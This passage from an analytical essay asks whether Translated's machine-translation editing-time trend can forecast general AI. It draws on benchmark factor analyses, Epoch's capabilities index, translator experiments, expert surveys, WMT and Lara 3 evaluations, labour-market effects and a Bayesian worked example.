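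*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) reports that a single general factor explains 90% of the variance in 19 models' scores on five benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. Across a slightly wider set of benchmarks, every pair correlated positively, and the average correlation was 0.82. Studies of more models found lower shares. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reports 66% for 591 models, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75% for 156 models on ten benchmarks. All three figures are higher than the 40–50% typical of people.

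Part of the difference probably comes from the choice of tests. Ilić and Gignac thought their benchmarks were more alike than the tests psychologists give to people, which would inflate the share. They declined to call the factor "artificial general intelligence" because they would expect such intelligence to show in spatial tests as well as verbal ones. The 2026 evaluation of 156 models likewise describes the strong agreement as a weakness of current benchmarks, many of which measure nearly the same thing.

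The correlations also depend on which models are compared. If six-year-olds and adults took the same tests, the adults would do better on nearly all of them, and a general factor would explain most of the differences. Mixing small models with huge ones, or old ones with new ones, has a similar effect. The correlations are real, but they partly reflect how much the models differ in overall quality.

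None of the five benchmarks in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* tests translation, so the paper's 90% figure doesn't show whether translation shares the general factor. It probably does to some extent, since a translator has to understand the text and know something about its subject. But a second, smaller pattern accounts for 7% of the differences. It separates the benchmarks that the paper associates with fluency and execution (school mathematics and programming) from those it associates with reasoning (competition mathematics and graduate-level science). If ordinary translation depends more on fluency, a model that gets much better at hard reasoning may improve only slightly at translation.

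### How the Epoch Capabilities Index combines tests

An analysis like the one with 19 models needs scores for every model on every test. This is difficult over several years, because tests that were hard for old models are too easy for new ones. Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids the problem by using item response theory, a method that education researchers developed to compare students who took different exams.

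Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score that a model should get on a benchmark:

expected score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is the benchmark's slope, which sets how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates all three from the scores alone, without using the models' release dates or the computation spent on them. It then sets the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 has 150.

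Because slopes differ, the same general progress can look fast on one benchmark and slow on another. Epoch compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of about 145. When a model's capability rises from 140 to 150, its expected score goes from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, but from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

Difficulty has an even larger effect. Suppose a translation test has a difficulty of 125 and a slope of 0.15, both invented for this example.

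| Capability on the index | 120 | 130 | 140 | 150 | 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score on the translation test | 32% | 68% | 90% | 98% | 99% |

Capability rises by ten points at each step, but the test score rises by 36 points at the first step and by only about two at the last. Someone who followed only the translation test would think progress had nearly stopped. The two measures still move together, in that a more capable model never scores lower.

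Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists the 59 benchmarks behind the index, which range from chess puzzles and advanced mathematics to creative writing and the use of office software. None is dedicated to translation, although some of the broader ones may include a few translation questions. A rise in the index is therefore not direct evidence that translation has improved.

The index also doesn't cover the years of Translated's line, which ends in 2022. Epoch leaves out models from before 2023 because too few scores exist for them. More data would not solve this for most of the engines that Translated's freelancers used, because those engines only translate. Epoch includes a model only if it has usable scores on at least four benchmarks, and a translation engine can't do other tasks, such as mathematics problems, so it has no general score that its translation score could correlate with.

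Benchmark scores can also rise together because large developers tune their models to the same well-known tests. Epoch acknowledges in its *FAQ* that such tuning can lead the index to overestimate some models. Epoch runs some tests itself and collects other results from independent leaderboards, which reduces the effect of companies reporting only their best scores but doesn't stop developers from preparing for the tests.

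### Correlation between models and correlation over time

Even if translation tests correlated strongly with the rest, that would show only that the models that are best at other things are usually also best at translation. Translated's argument depends instead on general ability improving over the years at a rate related to the improvement in translation. The table uses invented scores for small, medium and large models from two different years to show how the two abilities can correlate across models without improving at related rates.

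| Model | General score, 2024 | Translation score, 2024 | General score, 2026 | Translation score, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 40 | 70 | 60 | 71 |
| Medium | 50 | 75 | 70 | 76 |
| Large | 60 | 80 | 80 | 81 |

In each year the two scores are perfectly correlated, and a model that scores ten points higher on general ability scores five points higher on translation. Between the two years, however, every model's general score rises by 20 points and its translation score by only one. A forecaster who saw that one-point gain and applied the 2024 relationship would estimate that general ability had risen by two points.

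Translation could track general ability more closely among models from the same year than across years. This could happen if size made a model better at everything, while new methods helped mainly with mathematics and programming. Models from the same year would differ mostly in size, so their scores on different tasks would rise together. Changes from year to year would come mostly from the new methods, which would improve translation less.

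A strong correlation between translation and other abilities does not show that they are connected. Any two quantities that both rise for ten years will correlate strongly over those years, as the price of a cinema ticket and the number of satellites in orbit might. A shared cause would be much more likely if progress in translation had sped up and slowed down in the same years as progress in other abilities. This comparison is not possible if translation improved at a constant rate.

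Evidence about how performance on many tasks changes over time is harder to find than evidence about how models compare. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked whether AI improves in "crashing waves", which suddenly transform a narrow set of tasks, or in "rising tides", which gradually lift many tasks. They collected more than 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged how well language models did on 6,000 text-based tasks from an official American list of occupations, and found mostly rising tides. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the models' success rate rose from roughly 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to more than 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

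This finding supports a shared trend better than the factor analyses do, because it concerns change over time. Translation is a text-based task, so performance on it probably rose with the others. But Mertens and colleagues chose tasks that language models could attempt, which excludes much of the work where AI is likely to lag, such as handling physical objects. The finding also describes general-purpose models from 2024 onwards, not the specialised engines behind Translated's line.

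### Larger models and faster translators

The most direct test of a shared cause is Merali's 2024 experiment, in which translators worked faster using models trained with more computation. Developers add computation to improve a model at many tasks, so the experiment shows how much this helps translation.

Merali recruited the translators through two freelancing websites and required at least a year of professional experience. Each translated six texts, including summaries of economics papers, a question to a British minister about a bad harvest, and literary prose about a failing relationship.

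Three more experienced professionals graded each translation on a seven-point scale. Participants received $10 for finishing and, to encourage careful work, another $2 for every text graded six or higher. The table shows the average effect of using a more heavily trained model. A 70-fold increase is roughly the step from one numbered generation of OpenAI's GPT models to the next.

| Outcome | Tenfold increase in training computation | 70-fold increase |
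|---|---|---|
| Time per task | 12.3% less | 22.7% less |
| Grade | 0.18 standard deviations higher (0.25 points) | 0.33 standard deviations higher |
| Earnings per minute, with bonuses | 16.1% more | 29.7% more |

Translators who used stronger models worked faster, and their translations received higher grades. If they had saved time simply by trusting the models more and checking less, the grades should have fallen, unless the drafts improved enough to make up for it.

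The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Given Merali's standard error, each tenfold increase in computation could plausibly cut the time by anywhere from about 5% to about 20%. A second calculation, which assumes that each tenfold increase cuts the time by the same percentage, puts the reduction at about 9%. The models spanned only a little more than a hundredfold range of computation, and Merali cautions that the experiment covered a single skill and short tasks.

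Merali assigned translators to models at random, but the models trained with more computation were probably also newer, with better data and training methods. The 12.3% is therefore the gain from moving to a more heavily trained model, including any other improvements that came with it. That is close to what one needs to know to judge whether translation benefits from general progress in AI.

The experiment does not show that other abilities improve in proportion to translation. Merali assumed that they do in order to estimate how much AI would raise productivity in the whole American economy. Earlier studies had found that AI raised productivity by 14% in customer support and 40% in professional writing, but with smaller models than the best of 2024. In translation, models of those sizes delivered 54.9% and 72.8%, respectively, of the gain from the largest model tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.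 Applying the same proportions, Merali estimated that the best model would have raised productivity by 25.5% (14 ÷ 0.549) in customer support and 54.9% (40 ÷ 0.728) in writing.

This is an unusually precise version of the idea that translation is a proxy, but it is assumed rather than shown. Merali thought the assumption was cautious because translation is one of the occupations most exposed to AI. But if translators gain unusually much from moving to a larger model, applying their pattern to other jobs would exaggerate the gains there. Testing the assumption requires similar experiments in other occupations. Merali has since run one on consulting, data analysis and management tasks, and comparing its results with those for translators would test the assumption better than any correlation between benchmarks.

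The experiment also leaves out more recent progress. Its largest model scores 130 on Epoch's index, 20 points below GPT-5. If translation gets close to its ceiling while other tasks can still improve, the connection Merali measured among 2024 models could be much weaker among later ones.

### The acceleration of 2024

Events after 2022 offer a rough test of whether the line tracks progress in AI generally. Translated reported no change in its slope, although OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020 and ChatGPT near the end of the series. Epoch AI later found, in *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, that the best score on its index rose about 15 points a year after April 2024. This was about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year.

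Suppose a forecaster had taken the straight line as a sign that AI as a whole was advancing at a steady rate, and had expected the index to keep rising by 8 points a year. He would have predicted a rise of about 13 points between April 2024 and the end of 2025. The index actually rose by about 25 points, or 15 points a year. His forecast would have been 12 points too low after 20 months, which is more than half the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

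He could hardly have foreseen the acceleration from the line, because its data came from specialised engines, while the acceleration came in general-purpose models that Translated's freelancers had barely begun to use. Extending a straight line also means assuming that the rate will not change. A straight line up to 2022 was about as likely whether or not AI was going to speed up in 2024, so it was not evidence for either.

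This criticism is weaker than it may seem, because few measures of past performance reveal a change in pace before it happens. The index itself showed the acceleration only afterwards. A better guide in 2022 would have been information about what developers were about to do, such as how much computing power they had ordered and which new training methods looked promising.

The April 2024 date is also approximate. Epoch AI's method identifies a single point at which the trend changes, but Epoch AI notes that real accelerations may be more gradual. If the pace picked up gradually over 2023 and 2024, the change may have started sooner after Translated's series ended.

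Translation progress may also have sped up in 2024, with the published series ending too early to show it. But it didn't have to speed up, even if translation depends entirely on general capability. In the invented translation test above, progress slows even when general progress nearly doubles in speed, from 8 to 15 index points a year. Going from 130 to 140 on the index adds about 22 points to a model's test score and takes 15 months at the slower rate, so the score rises by about 18 points a year. Going from 140 to 150 adds only about 7 points and takes eight months at the faster rate, so the score rises by about 11 points a year.

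Editing time could behave the same way, since it also has a floor. A measure of translation tracks general progress best while translation is still difficult for the best models, and it becomes less useful as they approach professional quality. By the time the line reached parity, it would therefore provide almost no information about anything other than translation.

### How far progress differs between kinds of work

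METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by a model's task horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate. Length here means the time a skilled person needs to do the task. METR first measured this on software and research tasks and found that the horizon for 50% success had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Those tasks are a small part of human work, so METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the comparison to other fields.

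METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that horizons in the other fields also grew exponentially, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. In preliminary figures for the 2025 comparison, the horizon for operating a computer autonomously was about a hundredth of those for software, science questions and mathematics contests. Those figures did not include translation.

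Epoch AI's *Where is my ten minute AGI* gives an example of how uneven AI performance can be. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, people succeeded about 73% of the time and typically needed less than two minutes per task. The best AI systems of the time succeeded a little over 40% of the time. Yet AI systems could already find information in texts that would take most people days to read.

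Suppose two kinds of work both have horizons that double every seven months, but one horizon is 100 times longer than the other. A hundredfold increase takes between six and seven doublings, so the work with the shorter horizon is almost four years behind. If the gap is 10,000-fold, the delay is nearly eight years. With a doubling time of four months, the delays are a little over two years and about four and a half years.

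On these assumptions, an early success would be a useful sign of later ones, and a forecaster who knew the gap could estimate the delay. But that estimate depends on equal doubling times. If the slower kind of work doubled only every 14 months, the gap would grow 64-fold over seven years. A trend in one field would then be weak evidence of when another will reach the same level.

Translation is also hard to place on METR's scale, because a longer translation is not always a harder one. A 300-page manual takes a professional weeks, but software can translate it one passage at a time. An engine from 2015 could translate the whole manual in minutes, but poorly. Task horizon measures how long a task can be before the model fails, whereas Time to Edit measures how much correction each word needs. A long software project often requires someone to notice on the tenth day that a decision from the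 second day was wrong, and an engine can become excellent at translating the manual without gaining that ability.

Much translation work may also be closer to what AI does well than most jobs are. METR compares an eight-hour horizon to what a new employee or remote contractor could do in that time, rather than someone who knows the organisation well. Many freelance translators work like such contractors, translating texts for clients they know little about. Managers and senior engineers rely more on years of knowledge about colleagues, customers and past mistakes. This is a reason to expect AI to reach human level in translation earlier than in those jobs.

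### What AI researchers expected

AI researchers have long expected a wide gap between human-level translation and general AI. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported a 2016 survey of 352 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that AI would match people at translating languages by 2024, and a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by 2061, 37 years later.

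The survey defined high-level machine intelligence as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents might have given an earlier date for general AI if it had been defined as doing most intellectual work at least as well as people, which is a much lower standard. The survey's standard for translation was fairly low. Later surveys, which repeated all the tasks from 2016, label this milestone as a comparison with a "fluent amateur", whereas Translated's parity point uses a good professional as the benchmark.

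The survey has run three more times. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the questions as nearly identical across the first three editions, so their dates can be compared. The table gives the years by which the combined forecasts put the chance at 50%.

| Survey taken in | Respondents | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
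| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 (published September 2026) | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The dates for the first three surveys come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues. Those for the fourth come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), which gives 2059 instead of 2060 for the 2022 survey. The paper's chart of the 2022 and 2023 surveys includes translating text among the milestones that respondents expected between roughly 2025 and 2035, at least a decade before their date for all tasks. Portfolio gives no date for translation from the 2024 survey.

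The 2016 answers contradict the idea that solving translation is equivalent to creating general AI. If it were, the two would be equally likely by any given date. The respondents gave human-level translation a 50% chance by 2024, but high-level machine intelligence only a 10% chance by 2025.

Survey respondents could still have considered translation a useful early sign. Someone who expects translation in 2024 and everything else in 2061 might bring the 2061 date forward if translation arrived in 2020. They would have good reason to if translation came early because of an advance that made all AI training cheaper, but not if it came early because of a large new collection of translated texts. The surveys asked when each milestone would arrive, but not how much the arrival of one should change the forecast for another.

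Changes between editions of the survey are a rough substitute. From 2022 to 2023, the forecast date for all tasks came 13 years closer, while the dates for the 32 specific tasks in both surveys moved earlier by only one year on average. The difference is partly due to the wait for all tasks being longer to begin with. That wait fell by about a third, from about 37 years to 24. If the wait for a task expected in 2028 had also shrunk by a third, from six years in 2022 to four in 2023, its new date would have been 2027, one year earlier. The waits for narrow tasks and for all tasks could therefore have shrunk by the same proportion.

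Compared with the 2016 survey, however, the newer surveys gave later dates for 15 of the 18 specific tasks that the researchers could compare, even though the expected date for AI to do all tasks had moved earlier. The respondents in 2023 were not the same group as in 2016, but one would still not expect this pattern if experts judged general progress mainly by progress on separate tasks.

Small changes in wording also produced large changes in the answers. In 2023, people asked for the year by which machines would have a given probability of being able to do all tasks put the 50% date 17 years away. People asked for the probability by a given year put it 34 years away. The gap between the dates for all tasks and all occupations is even stranger, because a machine that can do every task should be able to do nearly every job. Grace and colleagues do not know what explains it, and they warn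 against treating the forecasts as a reliable guide. Portfolio notes that even the most recent answers date from December 2024 and that the sample probably contains too few people from the leading AI companies.

One question in the 2023 survey came close to Translated's method. Researchers estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their field had covered since they started working in it. Extending those rates forward, assuming no acceleration, gave a median of 19 years until the respondent's own field reached human level. The same survey's direct forecast for all tasks was 24 years. The two figures are close, but the first is a median over many fields, so half of the projections were shorter. Extrapolating from a field that was likely to reach human level early, as translation was, would have given too early a date for the rest.

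## What has happened in translation since the forecast

The straight line that Translated drew in 2022 does not reach the parity point until 2027, so it is too early to judge the original forecast. The company made a bolder forecast in February 2025, when it presented Lara, a translation engine built on a large language model. Translated (2025) said it expected to reach the "linguistic singularity" by the end of that year with a more powerful version of Lara. As in 2022, it defined the singularity by revision time.

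If editing time had stayed on the trend line, it would have been about 1.55 seconds per word in February 2025. To reach the forecast one second by December, it would then have had to fall by about 0.6 seconds a year, almost three times as fast as before. Translated was in effect predicting the kind of jump it had expected from earlier generations of engines but had not seen.

The year ended without an announcement of parity, and Translated does not appear to have claimed parity since then or to have published an average Time to Edit (TTE) for any year after 2022. *What Changes for Translators When AI Handles the First Draft*, an undated Translated article about working with Lara, says that TTE has declined linearly for over a decade and that parity is approaching fast, but it gives no figures. Even one figure would help, because the straight line and the slowing curves that fit the earlier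 averages differ by up to 0.3 seconds by the end of 2025.

### From editing time to error counts

Translated has also changed what it means by parity. After the launch of Lara's third version, Translated's *The world's most reliable AI translator* still listed "Reaching language singularity" under 2026, but defined it as the point where Lara translates as well as the best 1% of professionals, at least between the most common languages. Translated's *The Future of AI Translation* likewise defines the translation singularity as consistently matching top human performance in quality. Neither definition involves editing time. The new standard is more demanding than matching a good colleague, but vaguer, because quality has no agreed unit.

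Translated tracked Lara by its errors per thousand words. For *A Comprehensive Assessment of Lara's Translation Capabilities*, the company had Lara translate chats, customer reviews and product descriptions. Professionals from the middle of the company's network and from its top 1% translated the same material without software. Other professionals marked the errors without knowing who or what had produced each text. The company plotted the results on a chart titled "Our Progress Toward Language Singularity".

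In some ways this is a better test of parity than the 2022 graph, because people and machines translated the same texts and the reviewers could not favour either side. But chats and product descriptions are a small part of professional work. The results also can't extend the 2022 trend line, because the texts or the rules for counting errors must have been very different. In 2022 Translated counted about 50 errors per thousand words in machine output, while the scale of the new chart stops at 12, even though the chart includes a typical machine translation system.

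In February 2025 Translated said that Lara already made fewer errors than the average professional translator, but the company still expected to need most of a year to reach parity in revision time.

### The Lara 3 test

Translated announced Lara 3 on 30 July 2026. Translated's *Introducing Lara 3* (2026) reports the largest quality gain between any two versions of Lara, but mentions neither parity nor TTE. Earlier versions learned only by imitating professional translations. During training, Lara 3 also produces several translations of a sentence, an automatic judge rates them, and the training process reinforces the choices that were rated highly. Translated built the judge from the corrections and reasoning of its professional reviewers.

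Translated's evidence for the gain is an approval test described in its *Lara 3 Overview* (2026). Three professionals saw the anonymous output of five systems side by side and marked each translation as good or bad for professional use. A translation passed if at least two marked it good. The test covered 16,800 translations from English into 21 languages. Translated had run a similar test of the first Lara on 300 sentences in nine languages. The table gives the company's figures for both tests.

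| System | Passed in the first Lara's test | Passed in Lara 3's test |
|---|---|---|
| Lara | 65% | 82% |
| OpenAI's general-purpose model | 54–58% (GPT-4o) | 69% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Anthropic's general-purpose model | Not tested | 67% (Claude Fable 5) |
| DeepL | 54–58% | 57% |
| Google Translate | 54–58% | 53% |

A 13-point lead in a sample of this size is unlikely to be due to chance. The choice of texts matters more. On the texts from a public benchmark, Lara 3 only narrowly beat the two general-purpose models. Its larger leads came on travel, technology and finance texts that Translated supplied. In its launch press release, Translated (2026) attributes the wider margin on these texts to Lara's ability to adapt to each customer's terminology and style. That is a different skill from translating an unfamiliar text well. The company has published Lara's translations of the benchmark texts,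 so outsiders can check that part of the test.

The training method is another reason for caution. Lara 3 was trained against a judge modelled on Translated's reviewers, and reviewers from the company's own network then decided whether its translations passed. Such training would probably improve reviewers' approval more than results on measures it did not target.

The rise from 65% to 82% is also hard to interpret. DeepL and Google scored about the same in both tests, although the tests were well over a year apart. They may not have improved, or the second test may have been harder. Reviewers who see five translations on one screen may also judge the weaker ones against the best, so a system's pass rate could fall because its competitors improved.

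The test's main weakness as evidence of parity is that it included no human translation. Lara 3 has reached parity by this measure if a good colleague's work would have passed 80% of the time, but if that work would have passed 97% of the time, Lara 3 still fails about six times as often.

### Why approval, errors and time can disagree

An approval rate counts acceptable sentences, an error rate counts mistakes, and TTE counts seconds. An engine can improve on one of these without improving on the others. The next table compares three hypothetical engines on 1,000 words of text, divided into 50 sentences of 20 words each. It assumes that checking takes one second per word and that reviewers reject any sentence with an error.

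| | Engine A | Engine B | Engine C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences with errors | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| Time to fix each error | 5 seconds | 5 seconds | 100 seconds |
| Approval rate | 80% | 90% | 92% |
| Errors per thousand words | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Editing time per word, all sentences | 1.05 seconds | 1.05 seconds | 1.40 seconds |
| TTE, changed sentences only | 1.25 seconds | 1.50 seconds | 6.00 seconds |

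Engines A and B make the same number of errors, but B's errors are in half as many sentences, so more of its sentences pass. Engine C has the highest approval rate and the fewest errors, yet its drafts take the longest to edit. Its four errors could be legal terms that the translator has to research, while the errors of A and B are slips that anyone can fix quickly. The last row leaves out sentences that the translator did not change, as Translated does, which makes the differences even larger.

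Real engines may become more like C as they improve, because developers tend to fix the easy errors first. Approval could then rise for years while TTE fell slowly or even increased, so an approval rate of 82% can't be converted into a position on the 2022 graph. Translated advises its customers to track approval rate, TTE and errors per thousand words separately.

### Earlier claims of human parity

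Findings that machines translate as well as people depend heavily on the test. In 2018 Microsoft claimed parity with human translators for news translated from Chinese into English, based on scores from people who judged sentences one at a time. Later that year Samuel Läubli and two colleagues showed professional translators the same machine and human translations. The professionals had no clear preference on accuracy when they saw single sentences, but they preferred the human versions when they saw whole documents. Some mistakes are visible only across sentences, such as calling the same official a "director" in one sentence and a "manager" in the next.

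A second team, led by Antonio Toral, found that part of the Chinese material was itself a translation from English. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, so it is easier to translate back. On texts originally written in Chinese, the human translations were still better.

Both criticisms challenge the 2018 evidence for parity, but they don't show that parity is out of reach. They led researchers to test for parity with whole documents and professional judges more often, and to pay closer attention to where the source text came from.

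### Independent evaluations since 2024

The best record from outside the company Translated is the yearly evaluation at WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation. Its organisers collect new texts, gather translations of them from research groups, companies and general-purpose models, and have people judge many of the translations.

Large language models took the lead in 2024, when Claude, from Anthropic, and Tower, from the translation company Unbabel, did best. Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2024) summed up the year in the subtitle of *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, "The LLM Era is Here but ...".

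The 2025 WMT evaluation covered 60 systems and 30 language pairs, and people judged the translations for half of the pairs. In the subtitle of *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) called for an end to easy test sets. According to *The great LLM translation war pt 2* (2026), a blog post by the translation-software company Localazy, Google's general-purpose model Gemini 2.5 Pro came top in 14 language pairs. Human translations reached the top group in only 6 of 15 pairs. Conventional engines such as Google Translate and DeepL scored below the large language models.

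On this evidence, reviewers preferred at least one machine's translation to the human one in most of the language pairs. This result is stronger than Microsoft's because Microsoft tested its own system, while WMT used harder texts and its organisers come from many universities and companies. The organisers are not fully independent, since some work for companies whose systems took part, including Google. The human translations at WMT are also commissioned work of varying quality, not the best a professional can do. Reviewers scored the translations as they stood, and nobody timed how long they would take to edit.

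WMT planned to have people compare the systems directly in 2026 and to include every submission except obvious failures (WMT, 2026). The texts had also become harder. One group of 3,277 documents consisted mostly of video transcripts and social media posts, and reviewers judged 2,706 of them against the original video or screenshot. A translation system given only the words "put it over there" could not reliably identify what the speaker was pointing at.

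Kanojia, Lo and colleagues (2026) report some of the 2026 results in *In the Blind*, a study of these documents. Ten of their 16 language pairs had no human translation to use as a standard, so they tried to build one by machine. Seven models translated the documents under various instructions, and a program used automatic quality scores to choose the best version of each. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were among the most powerful general-purpose models. The other five were much smaller open models, including two built specifically for translation.

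Human reviewers rated the chosen translations level with those of the strongest competitors where the program had kept a version from one of the two powerful models, and up to 17 points lower where it had not. So the best general-purpose models were still at or near the top in 2026. This doesn't show that general training beats specialised training, because the specialised models were also far smaller. Lara 3 is a language model specialised for translation, and Translated's test suggests that specialisation still helps when the model is good enough.

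The same study shows that automatic scores are weak evidence about parity. Of the 3,277 translations that a first version of the program chose, a language detector flagged 154 as in the wrong language, though nine of these were false alarms. Out of 198 documents that should have been in Kazakh, 51 were in Russian. Fluent text had scored well even when it was in the wrong language. Among the best translations from 2025, one of the three scoring systems correlated with human ratings at 0.50 and the other two at only 0.17 and 0.07. Correlations shrink when only the best cases are included, but those are the cases that matter near parity.

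Progress also depends heavily on the language. For each 2025 paragraph, Kanojia and colleagues took the translation that people had rated highest, then averaged those ratings. The average was 98.7 out of 100 for Czech into German and 83.4 for English into Icelandic. This method overstates how well any single engine performs, since no one engine produced all the best translations. Still, the gap fits Trombetti's expectation that parity would come first for the largest languages.

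Older tests have meanwhile stopped being useful for the leading systems. *North Small Translate* (2026), a paper from the AI company Cohere, describes WMT24++, a test covering 55 languages and dialects, as mostly "solved" by the best systems and significantly easier than the 2026 test. Progress would appear to level off on the older test, even though engines still make many mistakes on the newest one. WMT results from different years therefore don't form a trend line that could replace Translated's.

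### Whether human translations are still the standard

If machines do better than the human translations in a test, matching those translations can no longer be the goal. *REBEAL* (2026), subtitled "Human References Are No Longer the Best Translation, and Metrics Do Not Notice", ranks human and machine translations together, using several years of WMT data in which professionals marked the errors in both.

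*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) ranks the 2026 entries using FACET, a program that finds and counts translation errors. People who translated from scratch came 13th on average, in the middle of the field, while people who corrected a machine translation came first or second in every language pair they entered.

FACET's ranking is automatic, so it could simply reflect a bias toward the style of machine-written text. Its developers left that question to the human evaluation. If the ranking is right, a machine could translate better than a typical professional working alone, yet a professional could still improve the machine's translation. Clients who need the best possible text would then have a reason to pay for post-editing even after machines reach parity.

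### Errors in published work

The Open Knowledge Association, a Swiss non-profit that has translated more than 10,000 Wikipedia articles with AI, studied 119 of them in ten language pairs. Translators changed 27% of the AI-generated text before publication, and the work took 1,068 hours, or about nine hours per article, according to *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden*, a Swedish news report by Realtid.

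Three quarters of the corrections fixed errors that the AI had introduced, and 5–6% of those errors changed the meaning of the original. The organisation's founder, John Zimmerman, concluded that the texts could not be released unchecked. He runs a project that employs people to do the checking, but he also promotes AI translation, so he has no obvious reason to exaggerate its faults.

The 27% can't be compared with Lara 3's pass rate, because it measures how much text was changed rather than how many sentences were rejected, and an encyclopaedia has its own rules about style and sources. It does suggest that translations could still need plenty of editing even if most of their sentences were acceptable. Checking can also miss errors. In spring 2026 Wikipedia's editors restricted several of the organisation's paid translators after finding invented material in their articles, including false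 references. Zimmerman replied that editors had flagged far fewer than 1% of the articles.

Specialists describe rare errors with serious consequences. Carol Bereuter, a medical translator, found an AI translation that had turned "μ" ("micro") into "milli", which makes a dose a thousand times too large. She said such errors had become harder to spot because the surrounding text now reads naturally. An error like this hardly affects an approval rate and takes a second to fix, but it could kill a patient if the translator misses it. All three of Translated's measures give it less weight than a hospital would.

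### Translators' work and pay

Economic evidence shows that machine translation reduced demand for translators before it reached parity with them. The economists Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes compared local labour markets in the United States and found that translator employment grew more slowly where people used Google Translate more. They did not find that employment fell, and their study mostly covers the years before large language models.

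Later surveys suggest more pressure on translators. In a survey by the Swedish trade union DIK, which Realtid also reports, 36% of translators said AI had made it harder to find work and 46% said it was pushing down pay. A third had changed careers or were considering it. These figures reflect translators' own impressions, and people who are struggling may be more likely to answer. Almega, a Swedish employers' organisation, had only anecdotal evidence that demand for translators had fallen.

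Trombetti was more optimistic. When he presented Lara in 2025, he said that demand for machine translation could grow 100-fold and demand for human translation tenfold. The prediction about machine translation looks easier to defend. Google Translate now handles about a trillion words a month, and by one estimate, direct sales of machine translation in 2025 were $1.4 billion. Measured from Christiano's 2021 guess of $100 million, sales grew by a factor of 1.9 a year, close to the doubling he expected. His guess may not have counted the same things as the 2025 estimate, but the result fits the steady growth he described better than it fits sudden change.

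Falling pay does not show that machines have reached parity. Clients can demand lower prices as soon as drafts save translators time, and drafts had been saving time for years when the 2022 line still stood at two seconds. Pay could fall sharply before parity and change little when machines reach it, if most routine work had already moved to cheap post-editing.

### What each outcome would mean for the claim

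In the 2025 WMT evaluation, reviewers rated machine translations above human ones in most of the language pairs, but the models that produced them still failed at many simple computer tasks. These results are evidence against the claim in Translated's 2022 press release that solving translation is equivalent to producing general AI. The claim would be refuted if Translated announced next year, with good data, that checking drafts from its Lara system takes no longer than checking a colleague's, and nobody had yet built an AI that can do most intellectual work.

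A defender of the equivalence could reply that this does not count as solving translation, because a machine must also handle the legal term that needs research and the word whose meaning depends on an unreleased video game. By that standard, reaching the parity point on the 2022 graph would not count as solving translation either, so the date when the line reaches it is not a forecast of general AI.

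The weaker claim, that translation gives early warning of general AI, depends on the order in which abilities arrive. The researchers surveyed in 2016 expected human-level translation decades before machines could do everything else. If translation is an early sign, it should approach professional quality well before AI does comparably well in fields such as mathematics and programming. Progress on Epoch AI's index, which includes tests of both, sped up in 2024, while Translated's own date for parity passed without an announcement. If AI makes large gains in those fields before translation reaches parity, the warning will have come too late for them, even if translation is still ahead of most office work.

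If average TTE stayed well above one second into the 2030s while general-purpose models kept improving, the straight-line forecast would be wrong, but that would not show that general AI was far away. The remaining time might come from reading, clients' preferences or a few very slow corrections, and it would not necessarily fall as models got better at everything else.

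## How far one trend should move a forecast

Even if Translated's figures are accurate and the trend is linear, a forecaster still has to decide how much to change her timeline. That depends on how probable she thinks such a trend would be if general AI comes early, compared with if it comes late.

### A worked update

Every probability in this example is invented. Before seeing the line, the forecaster gives general AI a 30% chance of arriving early, which for her means before 2035. She thinks a straight translation trend was 60% likely if general AI comes early and 50% likely if it comes late or never. The likelihood ratio is 60 ÷ 50, or 1.2, and Bayes' rule gives her new odds:

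new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Her old odds were 30 to 70, or 0.429. Multiplying by 1.2 gives 0.514, which is a probability of about 34%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 imaginary histories, 300 lead to early general AI, and 180 of those contain a straight trend. Of the other 700, 350 contain one. So 180 of the 530 histories with a straight trend, or about 34%, lead to early general AI.

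The next table keeps the 30% starting point and changes the other two numbers.

| Chance of a straight line if general AI is early | Chance if it is late | Likelihood ratio | New probability of early general AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 1.0 | 30% |
| 60% | 50% | 1.2 | 34% |
| 80% | 40% | 2.0 | 46% |
| 90% | 15% | 6.0 | 72% |
| 40% | 60% | 0.67 | 22% |

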